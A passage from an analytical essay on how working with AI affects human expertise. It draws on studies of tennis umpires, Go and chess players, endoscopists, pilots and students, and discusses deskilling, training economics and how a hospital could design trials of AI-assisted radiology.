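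The rules for correcting a call explain the shift. If a tennis umpire wrongly calls a ball in, a successful challenge gives the point to the player who deserved it. If he wrongly calls it out, play has already stopped, so he must decide whether to replay the point, and one of the players is often furious. Almog and colleagues estimate from a model of limited attention that umpires cared 37% more about wrong "out" calls once players could challenge. The tennis tour did not use Hawk-Eye to grade umpires in those years, so the pressure probably came from being corrected in public. Baseball umpires may feel it too. The catcher J.T. Realmuto says they dislike having a call overturned by less than a tenth of an inch.

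The shift toward calling more balls in happened to bring tennis umpires' calls closer to the true balance. Before review, about 52% of balls within 20 mm of the line were in, but umpires called only 43% of them in. Afterwards they called 49% in, against a true share of 51%. The same pressure would probably have biased umpires who had no bias to begin with. The data also suggest that umpires got no better at telling in from out on the closest balls, and only became more willing to call a doubtful ball in. In baseball, by contrast, training helped umpires judge the edge of the strike zone more accurately but did not reduce their home-team bias.

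This study also lacks a proper comparison group, since almost every tournament in the data after the spring of 2006 had review. The change took more than a year to appear fully, so a short trial would have missed much of it. Still, a similar change is plausible in a hospital. If software can overrule a radiologist, and her department discusses missed nodules in public but corrects false alarms quietly, she has a reason to report more nodules whether or not her reading has improved.

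Some tennis tournaments have since gone further and removed the line judges. Wimbledon did so in 2025, keeping 80 of them as on-court assistants with no say in the calls. According to City St George's' *You still cannot be serious!*, there seems to have been no formal way for players to challenge the system or for officials to override it. The system's reported margin of error, 2.2 mm, is far smaller than a line judge's. But during the tournament somebody switched it off by mistake, and there were no longer line judges to make the calls. Burges Salmon's *Fault or future* reports that the club blamed human error.

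## Players and clinicians who learn from a stronger machine

Baseball umpires train with cameras that measure where a pitch went, whereas players of the board game Go train with programs that can only predict which move is most likely to win. Go players therefore learn from predictions, as a radiologist would. Go is also unusually good for testing such training because professionals may not use programs during matches, so every tournament game shows their unaided performance, and databases record the moves of games going back decades.

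In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A professional game usually lasts a little over 200 moves. Until 2016, programs were much weaker than professionals. In March of that year, AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Players could study AlphaGo's games but not use the program. In February 2017, an update made the free program Leela stronger than any human, and the open-source Leela Zero followed in October.

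### Better moves after 2016

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) scored 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, KataGo, a very strong Go program, chose a move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The score is 100 minus the difference. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player scores 97.

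Scores barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The typical move improved by only about 0.6 points, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so these small gains add up.

The researchers also measured novelty. In each game they found the first move that created a sequence nobody in the database had played before, and subtracted its move number from 60, so a game that departs from all earlier games at move 10 scores 50. Novelty jumped after 2016, although it should fall over time because players need longer to reach something new as the database grows. New moves also got better. The first new move in a game scored about 0.6 points below other moves before strong programs existed, and about 0.1 below afterwards.

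Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs improved play by encouraging players to try new things, but they leave open whether novelty caused any of the gain. Novelty can't directly account for much of it, because each game has only one novel move among the 60 and the other 59 improved too.

### Which players gained

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) looks more closely at the release of Leela. It covers 749,190 moves, the first 30 from each of 24,973 games that 1,241 professionals played from 2015 to 2019. Leela Zero scored the moves in much the same way as KataGo did in the other study. Before Leela's release, a player's move gave up an average of 2.47 points of winning chance compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards the average loss was about 0.76 points (31%) smaller. The improvement was only about 0.2 points in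 the first quarter after the release and grew steadily from there. Serious errors, which cut a player's chance of winning by at least 10 points, became about a third less common.

Every professional had access to the programs, so the researchers compared players who probably used them a lot with players who probably used them less. Players under 27 improved about 0.2 points more than older ones. Players in China and South Korea, where interest in AlphaGo was intense, improved more than players in Japan, where it was weak. These comparisons probably understate the effect, because older players and players in Japan could use the programs too.

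Players at every skill level improved. The weakest fifth cut their losses by up to 49% and the best tenth by up to 45%, so the gap between them narrowed a little. Crazy Stone, an earlier program far weaker than professionals, brought no improvement when it came out in 2015. Extra practice against a computer was therefore not enough, and players seem to have needed one better than themselves.

### Seeing what the machine considered

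AlphaGo was already better than any human at Go in March 2016, but players gained little from watching it. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) shows this using 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. The gap between the players' moves and those of the program Leela Zero hardly shrank in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, but it shrank markedly once players could use Leela Zero themselves.

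AlphaGo's games showed players only the moves it had played, so they had to guess the reasons. Leela Zero displays the moves it considered, the chance of winning after each, and the sequence of moves likely to come next. Players can also enter their own move and see how the opponent should punish it. Shin, Kim and Kim call this access to the machine's reasoning, which overstates it because the program's output doesn't include reasons, though players can work them out by trying alternatives.

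South Korea's compulsory military service gave the researchers a comparison group, because men must serve for 18 to 24 months and players in the army had little access to the programs. The soldiers' moves did not improve reliably, while those of the other players did. But soldiers also had little time to practise and could play in a tournament at most once a month, so the comparison partly measures the effect of practising less. With so few games, a modest improvement among the soldiers would have been hard to detect.

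AlphaGo and Leela Zero differed in more than what they displayed. AlphaGo left a limited set of games, none chosen to suit a particular player's weaknesses, while Leela Zero could review every game a player had lost. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of seeing the alternatives from the benefit of getting unlimited reviews of one's own games. Players may also have needed the extra months to absorb what AlphaGo had shown them.

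Even so, the result is a reason for caution in radiology training. A trainee who reads 500 old images and sees only "nodule" or "no nodule" after each is like a player watching AlphaGo. That may be enough to teach her the system's answers, but if training also aims to teach the reasons behind them, it is a poor method. A tool equivalent to Leela Zero would let her cover or enlarge a shadow on the image and see how the probability of a nodule changes.

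### Better, or only more like the machine

All three studies judge moves by how highly a program rates them. Two of the studies, Choi and colleagues and Shin, Kim and Kim, used Leela Zero, which many of the players had trained with. A player who copied its harmless quirks would score higher without playing any better.

Shin and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in their 2023 study and tested whether players had simply memorised KataGo's choices. When they excluded the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's, the quality of the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choice.

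A competitive Go player disputes these tests in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* The tests are based on whole-board positions, which is how chess players memorise openings. Go players memorise patterns for a single corner, called *joseki*, and the corners hardly affect each other early in the game. A whole-board position can therefore be new even when every part of it is familiar. In the writer's example, a practice game stopped matching any game in a database of 80,000 at move 7, but both players had made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board up to move 36. Moves that differ from the program's first choice may also come from memory, because an opening position often has more than ten moves of nearly equal value and professionals know most of them. The writer concludes that players have copied the machine's openings but have not improved in the middle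 of the game, where most games are decided.

Research on the corner patterns supports the first half of that conclusion. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, followed the first eight moves in each corner across nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The pattern that became the most popular after Leela's release had almost never appeared before, but it soon made up 18.7% of all patterns. The combined share of the four most common patterns had stayed at 8–13% for about 15 years, then rose to as much as 37%. The best players converged the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 67% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 53% of those played by the bottom tenth.

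This also explains how novelty could rise while variety fell. Players dropped the old openings for new ones, and most chose the same new ones. A whole sequence could be new and still consist of a few popular patterns in different corners. The loss of variety does little harm in Go, because nobody pools several players' opinions as a hospital does with second readings.

#### The test of winning

Game results don't depend on a program's evaluation of the moves. The average winning rate can't rise, since every win is somebody else's loss, so Choi and colleagues looked at games between younger and older players. The younger players won 53.1% of these games in 2015 and 2016 and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After adjusting for rankings and other differences, the researchers estimated that the younger players' winning rate rose by 2.4 percentage points across all their games. Better opening moves account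 for about a fifth of that gain.

So the machine's openings do seem to help players win against humans, as well as making their moves more like Leela Zero's. The other four-fifths of the gain could come from better play later in the game or from ageing, since players under 27 are often still improving when older ones have begun to decline. If ageing explains part of the gain, the programs account for less of it.

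Winning more often does not rule out memorisation either, since a good memorised opening can win games and also saves time. Choi and colleagues' work on corner patterns found that players now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, where they can't prepare with a program. A player could therefore play the middle of the game better just by reaching it with more time on the clock.

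#### The test of later moves

According to the blog post, the 2021 study shows that the improvement ends at move 60. But the study found gains up to each player's 50th move, which is about move 100 of the game.

| Study | Moves scored | Scoring program | Where players improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin, Kim and Kim | Whole games | Leela Zero | Up to about move 100 of the game |
| Choi and colleagues | Mainly the first 30 moves | Leela Zero | Mostly the first 30 moves |
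| Shin and colleagues | First 60 moves | KataGo | Up to about move 50 |

The studies disagree about where the gains stop, but all of them find the largest or only gains early in the game. Choi and colleagues also repeated their comparison of younger and older players using more of each game. The younger players' extra gain was 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180. Averaging over more moves explains some of that drop, since a gain limited to the first 30 moves would shrink to 0.034 over 180. The difference between 0.050 and 0.034 implies an extra gain of roughly 0.02 points a move after move 30, or about a tenth of the gain in the opening. This figure is rough because many games end before move 180.

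The scoring method may hide some improvement later in the game. As the blog post explains, a mistake worth one point of territory can lower a player's chance of winning by 10 to 20 percentage points in an even game, but a player whose chance is already down to 10% can lose no more than 10. Late in a game one side is often far ahead, so mistakes barely change the chance of winning. The writer uses this to argue that the studies exaggerate the importance of the opening. It also weakens the writer's own claim that later play has not improved, because the method would barely detect a drop in late mistakes.

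Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, avoid this problem by counting as an error any move that loses more than three points of territory. They examined professional games played since 2016, up to the point where either side's chance of winning fell below 10%. Players made almost no errors in the first 40 moves. The error rate rose to 5–10% between moves 80 and 150 and approached 15% near move 180, perhaps because of harder positions, tiredness or lack of time. This fits the idea that players have memorised the opening. But the researchers give no error rates for games before 2016, so we can't tell from these figures whether play in the middle of the game has improved. They again used KataGo to judge the moves, and they warn that it may favour programs built like itself.

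The same study shows that the middle of the game has at least changed. Its measure of "tension" is high when many groups of stones are unsettled and affect one another. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger. Among professionals, it stayed roughly level from 1980 to 2007, then rose, most quickly in the years after AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues think professionals learned from the programs to leave more of the board unresolved. But some of the rise came before any program was strong enough to teach professionals, and a change of style is not necessarily an improvement.

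Professionals have learned better openings from the programs, probably in large part by memorizing them, and these openings help them win. There is only weak evidence that the programs have improved their judgement in unfamiliar positions.

### Chess computers as sparring partners

Chess players had a similar chance to learn from machines much earlier. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, chess computers became popular in the West in the late 1970s, while a shortage of microchips kept them out of the Soviet Union. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this difference to study over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games.

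Chess computers made people better players, mainly by standing in for scarce human training partners. According to Choi and colleagues, only players weaker than the computers benefited, which is consistent with the finding that Crazy Stone did not improve professional Go players.

The computers were an imperfect substitute because they did not make human mistakes. Gaessler and Piezunka found that players who trained with them did not learn to exploit the odd errors that people make. Similarly, a trainee radiologist who practised only with software might learn little about what tired colleagues overlook, which she needs to know when she checks their reports.

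### What carries over to clinicians

Choi and colleagues suggest that doctors can learn from AI in the same way, for example when reading chest and breast X-rays. Their data include no doctors, however, and the evidence on clinicians is much more limited than the evidence on Go. The Go studies follow hundreds of experts for years and always test them without the machine. The closest medical experiment described so far is the one on white blood cells. All its novices had practised with the AI's output, so ordinary practice could explain their small gain in accuracy.

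Go players' gains may not carry over to a hospital, for three reasons. First, Go programs are far better than every professional, while the AI in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. If professionals learned nothing from Crazy Stone because it was weaker than they were, the best fifth of radiologists may have little to learn from that AI. Second, a Go program can evaluate any move a player might have made, while most diagnostic systems give one probability per image. Third, a Go player knows who won by the end of the game, while a radiologist may never learn what the patient had.

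A randomised trial could settle the matter for a particular department. Three groups of trainees would practise on the same images for the same time. After each reading, one group would see the system's output, another the biopsy result, and the third neither. All of them would then read new images with the system off, including many that the system gets wrong. Comparing the first and third groups would show how much trainees learn from the system's output beyond what they learn from practice alone. Comparing the first and second would show how much learning the department gives up by using the system's output, which is quicker to obtain, instead of biopsy results.

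Such a trial has to be large. Suppose trainees' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 points, and chance on a 100-image test adds an error with a standard deviation of about 4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain, the trial would need about 90 trainees in each group, or about half that if each trainee also takes a test beforehand. Few hospitals have that many trainees, so several would have to run the trial together.

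A simpler option is to turn what the system has learned into a written rule, such as "a faint shadow of a certain shape deserves a second look even when the rest of the lung is clear." Unlike a stream of probabilities, a rule can be checked against old biopsy results before anyone learns it, and a trainee can remember it when the system is off. The department would still have to test whether people apply it correctly to new images.

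Whichever method the department chooses, it should test the trainees again several months later, because what they learned may fade, especially if they have read every image with the system on in the meantime.

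## Protect the skills that are still needed

A radiologist who reads every image with the system on may slowly get worse at reading without it. A trainee who has always worked with it may never learn to read alone, a problem that El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, call "never-skilling". The department can detect deskilling in an experienced radiologist by comparing her unaided score with her score from before the system arrived, if it recorded one. A trainee has no earlier score, so the department has to compare her with people who trained without the system, and after some years there may be no such people left in the department.

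*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills. The most direct evidence on whether this happens comes from colonoscopy, where hospitals can switch the AI on and off and count what doctors find.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist (a doctor who examines the inside of the body with a camera) searches the large bowel for growths and removes them. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's skill is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates get less bowel cancer afterwards. AI can analyse the video and mark anything that looks like a growth. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, it raised the detection rate by about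 8 percentage points.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to colonoscopies done without AI after doctors had started using it. Four Polish centres introduced the AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial in which it came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre, when the doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

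| | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Most of the endoscopists did worse and only four did better.

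The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have been healthier in ways that were not recorded, since the reason for the examination is unknown for 37% of all patients. The doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The recorded differences between patients matter less, because adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. Patients in the second period were a little younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it.

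With the AI on, the rate was 3 points lower than before the AI arrived, although the trials suggest it would rise. Perhaps the endoscopists had become less watchful and the AI made up for only part of that. But hurried doctors or healthier patients would also have lowered both rates measured after the AI arrived.

The fall was also much larger among women than men. The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The women therefore account for about two-thirds of the lost detections.

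Two of the four centres had high rates before the AI arrived, and their rates fell furthest. High rates are partly luck and tend to drop at the next measurement, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. Luck explains why the highest rates fell furthest, but not why rates fell at every centre, since it should have raised the low ones. Still, the result is fragile because it depends so heavily on five people.

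The fall may also not have affected detection of the growths that matter most. Endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063 against 0.062), but these are too rare for the study to rule out a substantial drop.

Three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less across the screen when they had AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors spend less time practising what the tool does reliably and turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. This becomes unsafe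 when the hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs for when the tool is off or wrong.

### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) took the AI away altogether in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. In the trial, 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the AI, with it, and after its removal. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

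| | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 endoscopists with 100–1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 endoscopists with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more with the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided detection had changed reliably by the third phase.

This result conflicts less with the Polish one than it seems. For the experienced group, the odds ratio between the first and third phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the result is compatible with a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while using it. If they mostly ignored its marks, they had little reason to become dependent on them. For the less experienced doctors, the third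 phase came on average about 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues also note that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore be a habit of waiting for the AI's marks that fades once doctors stop using it.

That explanation doesn't fit the results from a centre in Japan. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed the centre after it installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms, so its doctors also worked with and without AI over the same period. Across three years and 4,712 matched colonoscopies, unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived kept improving without it, while the others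 stayed level. The study tracked the trend after installation, so it is less suited to detecting a drop in the first weeks. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), notes that the study covers a single centre and that developers of the AI were on the research team.

A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found large adenomas more often without the AI, and that the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the unaided group. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But cancers are hard to overlook, so a difference that large could also mean that sicker patients were examined without AI. In either case, a hospital that tracks only the detection rate could miss a change in what its doctors are finding.

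*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) counts the Polish study as the only direct evidence on skills after exposure to medical AI, leaving out both of these. With them included, the evidence supports a warning that experienced doctors may do worse on days when the AI is off, but it does not show a lasting loss of ability.

### Pilots and accountants

Aviation has had longer to study how automation affects skills. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Because the study compared two kinds of job, it measures the effect of having little practice, whether the cause is automation or something else.

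Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they had (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*). The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing failed instruments. If the same is true in surgery, hospitals should worry more about surgeons losing the ability to make judgements they no longer make themselves than about them losing manual skill.

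Lenharo describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used an automated accounting system without AI for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. It is unclear from one group of accountants how common this is, but ten years of disuse is a much more plausible cause of forgetting than three months of occasional AI use.

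### Newcomers who learn with the machine

Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers working with the AI company Anthropic, ran a randomised trial described in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task that used a programming library new to them. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group was only slightly faster, and the difference could be due to chance. According to Lenharo, the AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill an engineer needs to check an AI's work.

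How people used the assistant seems to have affected their quiz scores. Participants who handed it the whole task, relied on it more as they went, or kept asking it to fix their errors averaged under 40%. Those who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged at least 65%, as did those who asked it to explain the code it produced. However, no pattern had more than about seven people in it, and participants chose their own, so the more curious or capable engineers may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so the trial measured what people had learned in one sitting, not the effects of a year of work.

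Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a larger experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised problems and then sat an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, others had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third group had a version of the assistant that gave hints instead of answers. Teachers had supplied this last version with solutions and common mistakes.

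| Practised with | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Assistant that gave hints | 127% higher | no reliable difference |

Students with the ordinary assistant often asked for the answer. The assistant that gave hints avoided the harm, but its students' much better practice scores did not carry over to the exam either. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked both assistants above the textbook.

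Customer support gives the opposite result. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied about 5,000 support agents at a software company that introduced an AI to suggest replies during customer chats. Agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the newer and less skilled ones improved most. When the system failed, agents who had used it for some time still finished chats faster than they had before it was introduced, and the gain was larger for those who had followed its suggestions more closely.

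Several differences between the two settings could explain this. The AI had learned from the conversations of the best agents, so its suggestions showed newcomers what a good reply looks like. Agents read each suggestion, decided whether to send it and saw the customer's reaction, hundreds of times. The students got an answer, often a wrong one, and moved on. The outage measure is also narrower than an exam, because it captures how fast agents solve familiar problems and little about how they would handle unfamiliar ones. As with the Go players, who studied programs to play better alone, people seem to keep what they learn from a machine when they work to understand it.

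Newcomers are also the most inclined to rely on AI. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026). Those early in their careers often responded to every alert, while most of those late in their careers had stopped using the AI because they found it distracting. Thirteen interviews are too few to establish a pattern, but the findings fit the Norwegian trial, where only the less experienced gained from the AI.

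### How much loss an organisation can bear

A fall in unaided skill matters in proportion to how often people work unaided. Suppose the machine adds $g$ points of accuracy when it is on, unaided skill falls by $d$ points, and people handle a share $s$ of cases without the machine. Compared with never having bought it, the average change is

$$(1-s)\,g - s\,d$$

This is positive as long as

$$s < \frac{g}{g+d}$$

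With the 8-point gain from the colonoscopy trials and the 6-point fall from Poland, the AI would raise a hospital's overall detection rate as long as fewer than 8/14, or 57%, of colonoscopies were done without it. A hospital that uses the AI for at least half its colonoscopies would meet that condition.

The calculation is valid only if $g$ compares assisted work with unaided work from *before* the AI was introduced. Trials usually compare it with unaided work at the time of the trial. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the doctors in those trials may already have got worse at working alone, which would make the AI look better than it is. If their unaided rate had fallen by 6 points, an 8-point gain in the trial would be a gain of only 2 points over the original rate, and the limit would drop to 2/8, or 25%. In the Polish centres, the assisted rate was below the original one. Taken at face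 value, this means $g$ was negative and no share of assisted cases would have made up for the loss, although the difference between those two rates could be chance.

The calculation also leaves out the skill of catching the machine's errors, which people need when the machine is on. In the department's test, radiologists who saw the system's output corrected 70 of its mistakes and reached 85% accuracy, compared with 80% alone, so $g$ is 5. Suppose their own reading deteriorates until they correct only 50. If nothing else changes, their assisted accuracy falls to 83% and $g$ to 3. With a $d$ of 6, the limit falls from 45% to 33%. A hospital that measured $g$ only once, in the first months, would miss this decline.

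Two experiments that Sánchez reviews suggest how much the ability to catch AI errors matters and how easily it fails. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, even inexperienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so only 20% of the time, compared with 46% for very experienced readers. In the other, ten British breast-screening readers saw 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. Both experiments measured over-reliance in a single session and included far more AI errors than a hospital would see. But experience gave readers some protection in the first experiment, so a department whose readers become less experienced will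 probably catch fewer errors.

Unaided skill has other uses that $s$ does not include. The random checks of automated images and the panels that set reference standards both need radiologists who can read without the system's answer. Some losses of skill don't matter, though. If the system measures nodules more accurately than anyone and a spare copy is always available, the department can let its radiologists lose the ability to measure them by hand.

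### Who pays to train the next expert

A firm may have little reason to protect the skills that its whole profession needs. As the economist Gary Becker explained in the 1960s, a firm that pays to teach someone a skill other firms also want may lose her to a competitor that paid nothing. Apprenticeship avoids this problem because the trainee pays for her own teaching by doing routine work for less than it is worth.

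AI can break this arrangement. In an invented example, a trainee at a law firm does routine work worth $50,000 a year. The firm pays her $35,000 and spends $15,000 of a partner's time teaching her, so it breaks even. Then software starts doing the same work for $10,000. Her work is now worth only $10,000 to the firm, so it loses $40,000 a year by employing her. For the firm to break even, she would have to work for nothing and pay it $5,000 a year, which few people can afford even if the career is worth it.

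Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model apprenticeships in which novices accept low pay in return for training. In the model, AI lowers the value of a novice's work, which makes her harder to train at a profit, but it can also raise what a fully trained expert earns, which makes a novice willing to accept low pay for longer. Apprenticeships survive if the second effect is strong enough relative to the first. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, argues that because novices learn by working beside experts, automating novices' tasks raises output today but leaves the next generation of experts less skilled. No firm bears the full loss, so firms automate too much entry-level work.

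Both are theoretical models, and their conclusions depend on people learning through routine work. If a machine can teach workers as well as replace them, training becomes cheaper and the problem shrinks. The suggested replies in customer support seem to have taught workers in this way. The argument is also weaker in medicine, where many governments pay for specialist training. But public funding doesn't remove the problem, because trainees still see few normal lungs if their hospital lets the system clear every normal chest X-ray.

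### Measures, tested and untested

Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now." The best-tested measure is for learners. In a large randomised experiment, an assistant that gave hints instead of answers removed the loss of skill. Nobody has run an equally good test of a measure for experienced professionals.

**Unaided sessions** are the most common proposal. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and El Tarhouny and Farghaly recommend the same for trainees. Evidence from pilots supports this indirectly, since those with more recent practice tended to fly better manually. In the Polish study, however, endoscopists did nearly half their colonoscopies with the AI off, far more unaided practice than any hospital is likely to schedule, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If the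 fall was real, working without the AI isn't enough to preserve the skill. Sessions might help more if doctors then learned what they had missed, for example from a second look with the AI on, but this is also untested.

**Periodic tests without the machine** cannot preserve a skill, but a department needs them to know whether it is losing one. Sánchez proposes such audits and notes that they still need validation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22% in one endoscopist's detection rate, a hospital would need more than 800 of her unaided colonoscopies from before the AI was introduced and as many from after. In the Norwegian trial, no endoscopist did more than 325 in a phase. A colonoscopy unit can therefore monitor its endoscopists as a group but not individually. Individual monitoring is easier in radiology, where every radiologist can read the same set of old images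 with known outcomes. The department should run the first test before it switches the system on, since it can't recover that baseline later.

**Answering first**, before the system's output appears, keeps the radiologist practising the whole judgement and gives the department a running record of her unaided accuracy at no extra cost. No experiment has tested whether it preserves skill over months. People who know that help is coming may try less hard, and Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. Answering first also doesn't stop people from adopting the machine's errors, as Glickman and Sharot's dot experiment showed. In colonoscopy it would require a second pass through the bowel, since the AI marks the video as the doctor watches.

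**Teaching people about AI** seems to help less than its popularity suggests. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language-model advice containing deliberate errors still reasoned worse than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped a little, but it did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice.

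Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without AI in a random order. A radiology department could run a modest version by switching the AI off in randomly chosen weeks and comparing unaided readings from the first year with those from the second. A few radiologists would have to work without the AI throughout so that the department could tell lost skill from a change in its patients.

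## Judge the arrangement by its results in use

Switching the system off in randomly chosen weeks would show how the radiologists' skills had changed. It could also show whether the arrangement as a whole is good for patients. Tests on old images can't settle that, because radiologists may work differently when reading current patients' scans and the patients keep changing.

### What to randomise

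The simplest trial randomly assigns each new image to one arrangement or the other. The same radiologists work under both, so differences between them cancel out. The weakness is carry-over, because working with the system can change how radiologists read without it. As in the colonoscopy trials, the system will look better than it is if they have got worse at reading alone, and worse than it is if they have learned from it.

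Randomising radiologists rather than images removes most of the carry-over but makes the result much less precise. Suppose 20 radiologists read 500 images each and get about 80% right, and their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A trial that randomises images has an 80% chance of detecting a gap in accuracy of about 2 points. If it randomises radiologists instead, it can reliably detect only a gap of about 6 points, because several of the best readers may end up in the same group by chance. Comparing whole hospitals is harder still, but it is necessary when the arrangement changes something that everyone shares, such as how long patients wait for a report.

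A third group, in which the system decides alone, would show whether the radiologists add anything. An organisation can include such a group where mistakes do little harm. Where letting the system decide alone would be unethical or illegal, the department can have it record an answer for every image, including those that radiologists read without seeing its answer, and score the answers later. This estimate is subject to the selective labels problem: a patient whom the system flags and the radiologist clears seldom has a biopsy, so the department often can't tell which was right.

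The trial should measure what happens to patients. Agreement with the system is useless as a measure, because people who see its answer will agree with it more often whether or not it is right. After the trial, the department should still have radiologists read a small random share of images, perhaps 5%, before they see the system's answer. Otherwise, if missed nodules become more common two years later, the department will not know whether the software, the radiologists or the patients have changed. The radiologists can check the system's answer before they send their reports, so these patients lose nothing.

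### Breast screening in Sweden

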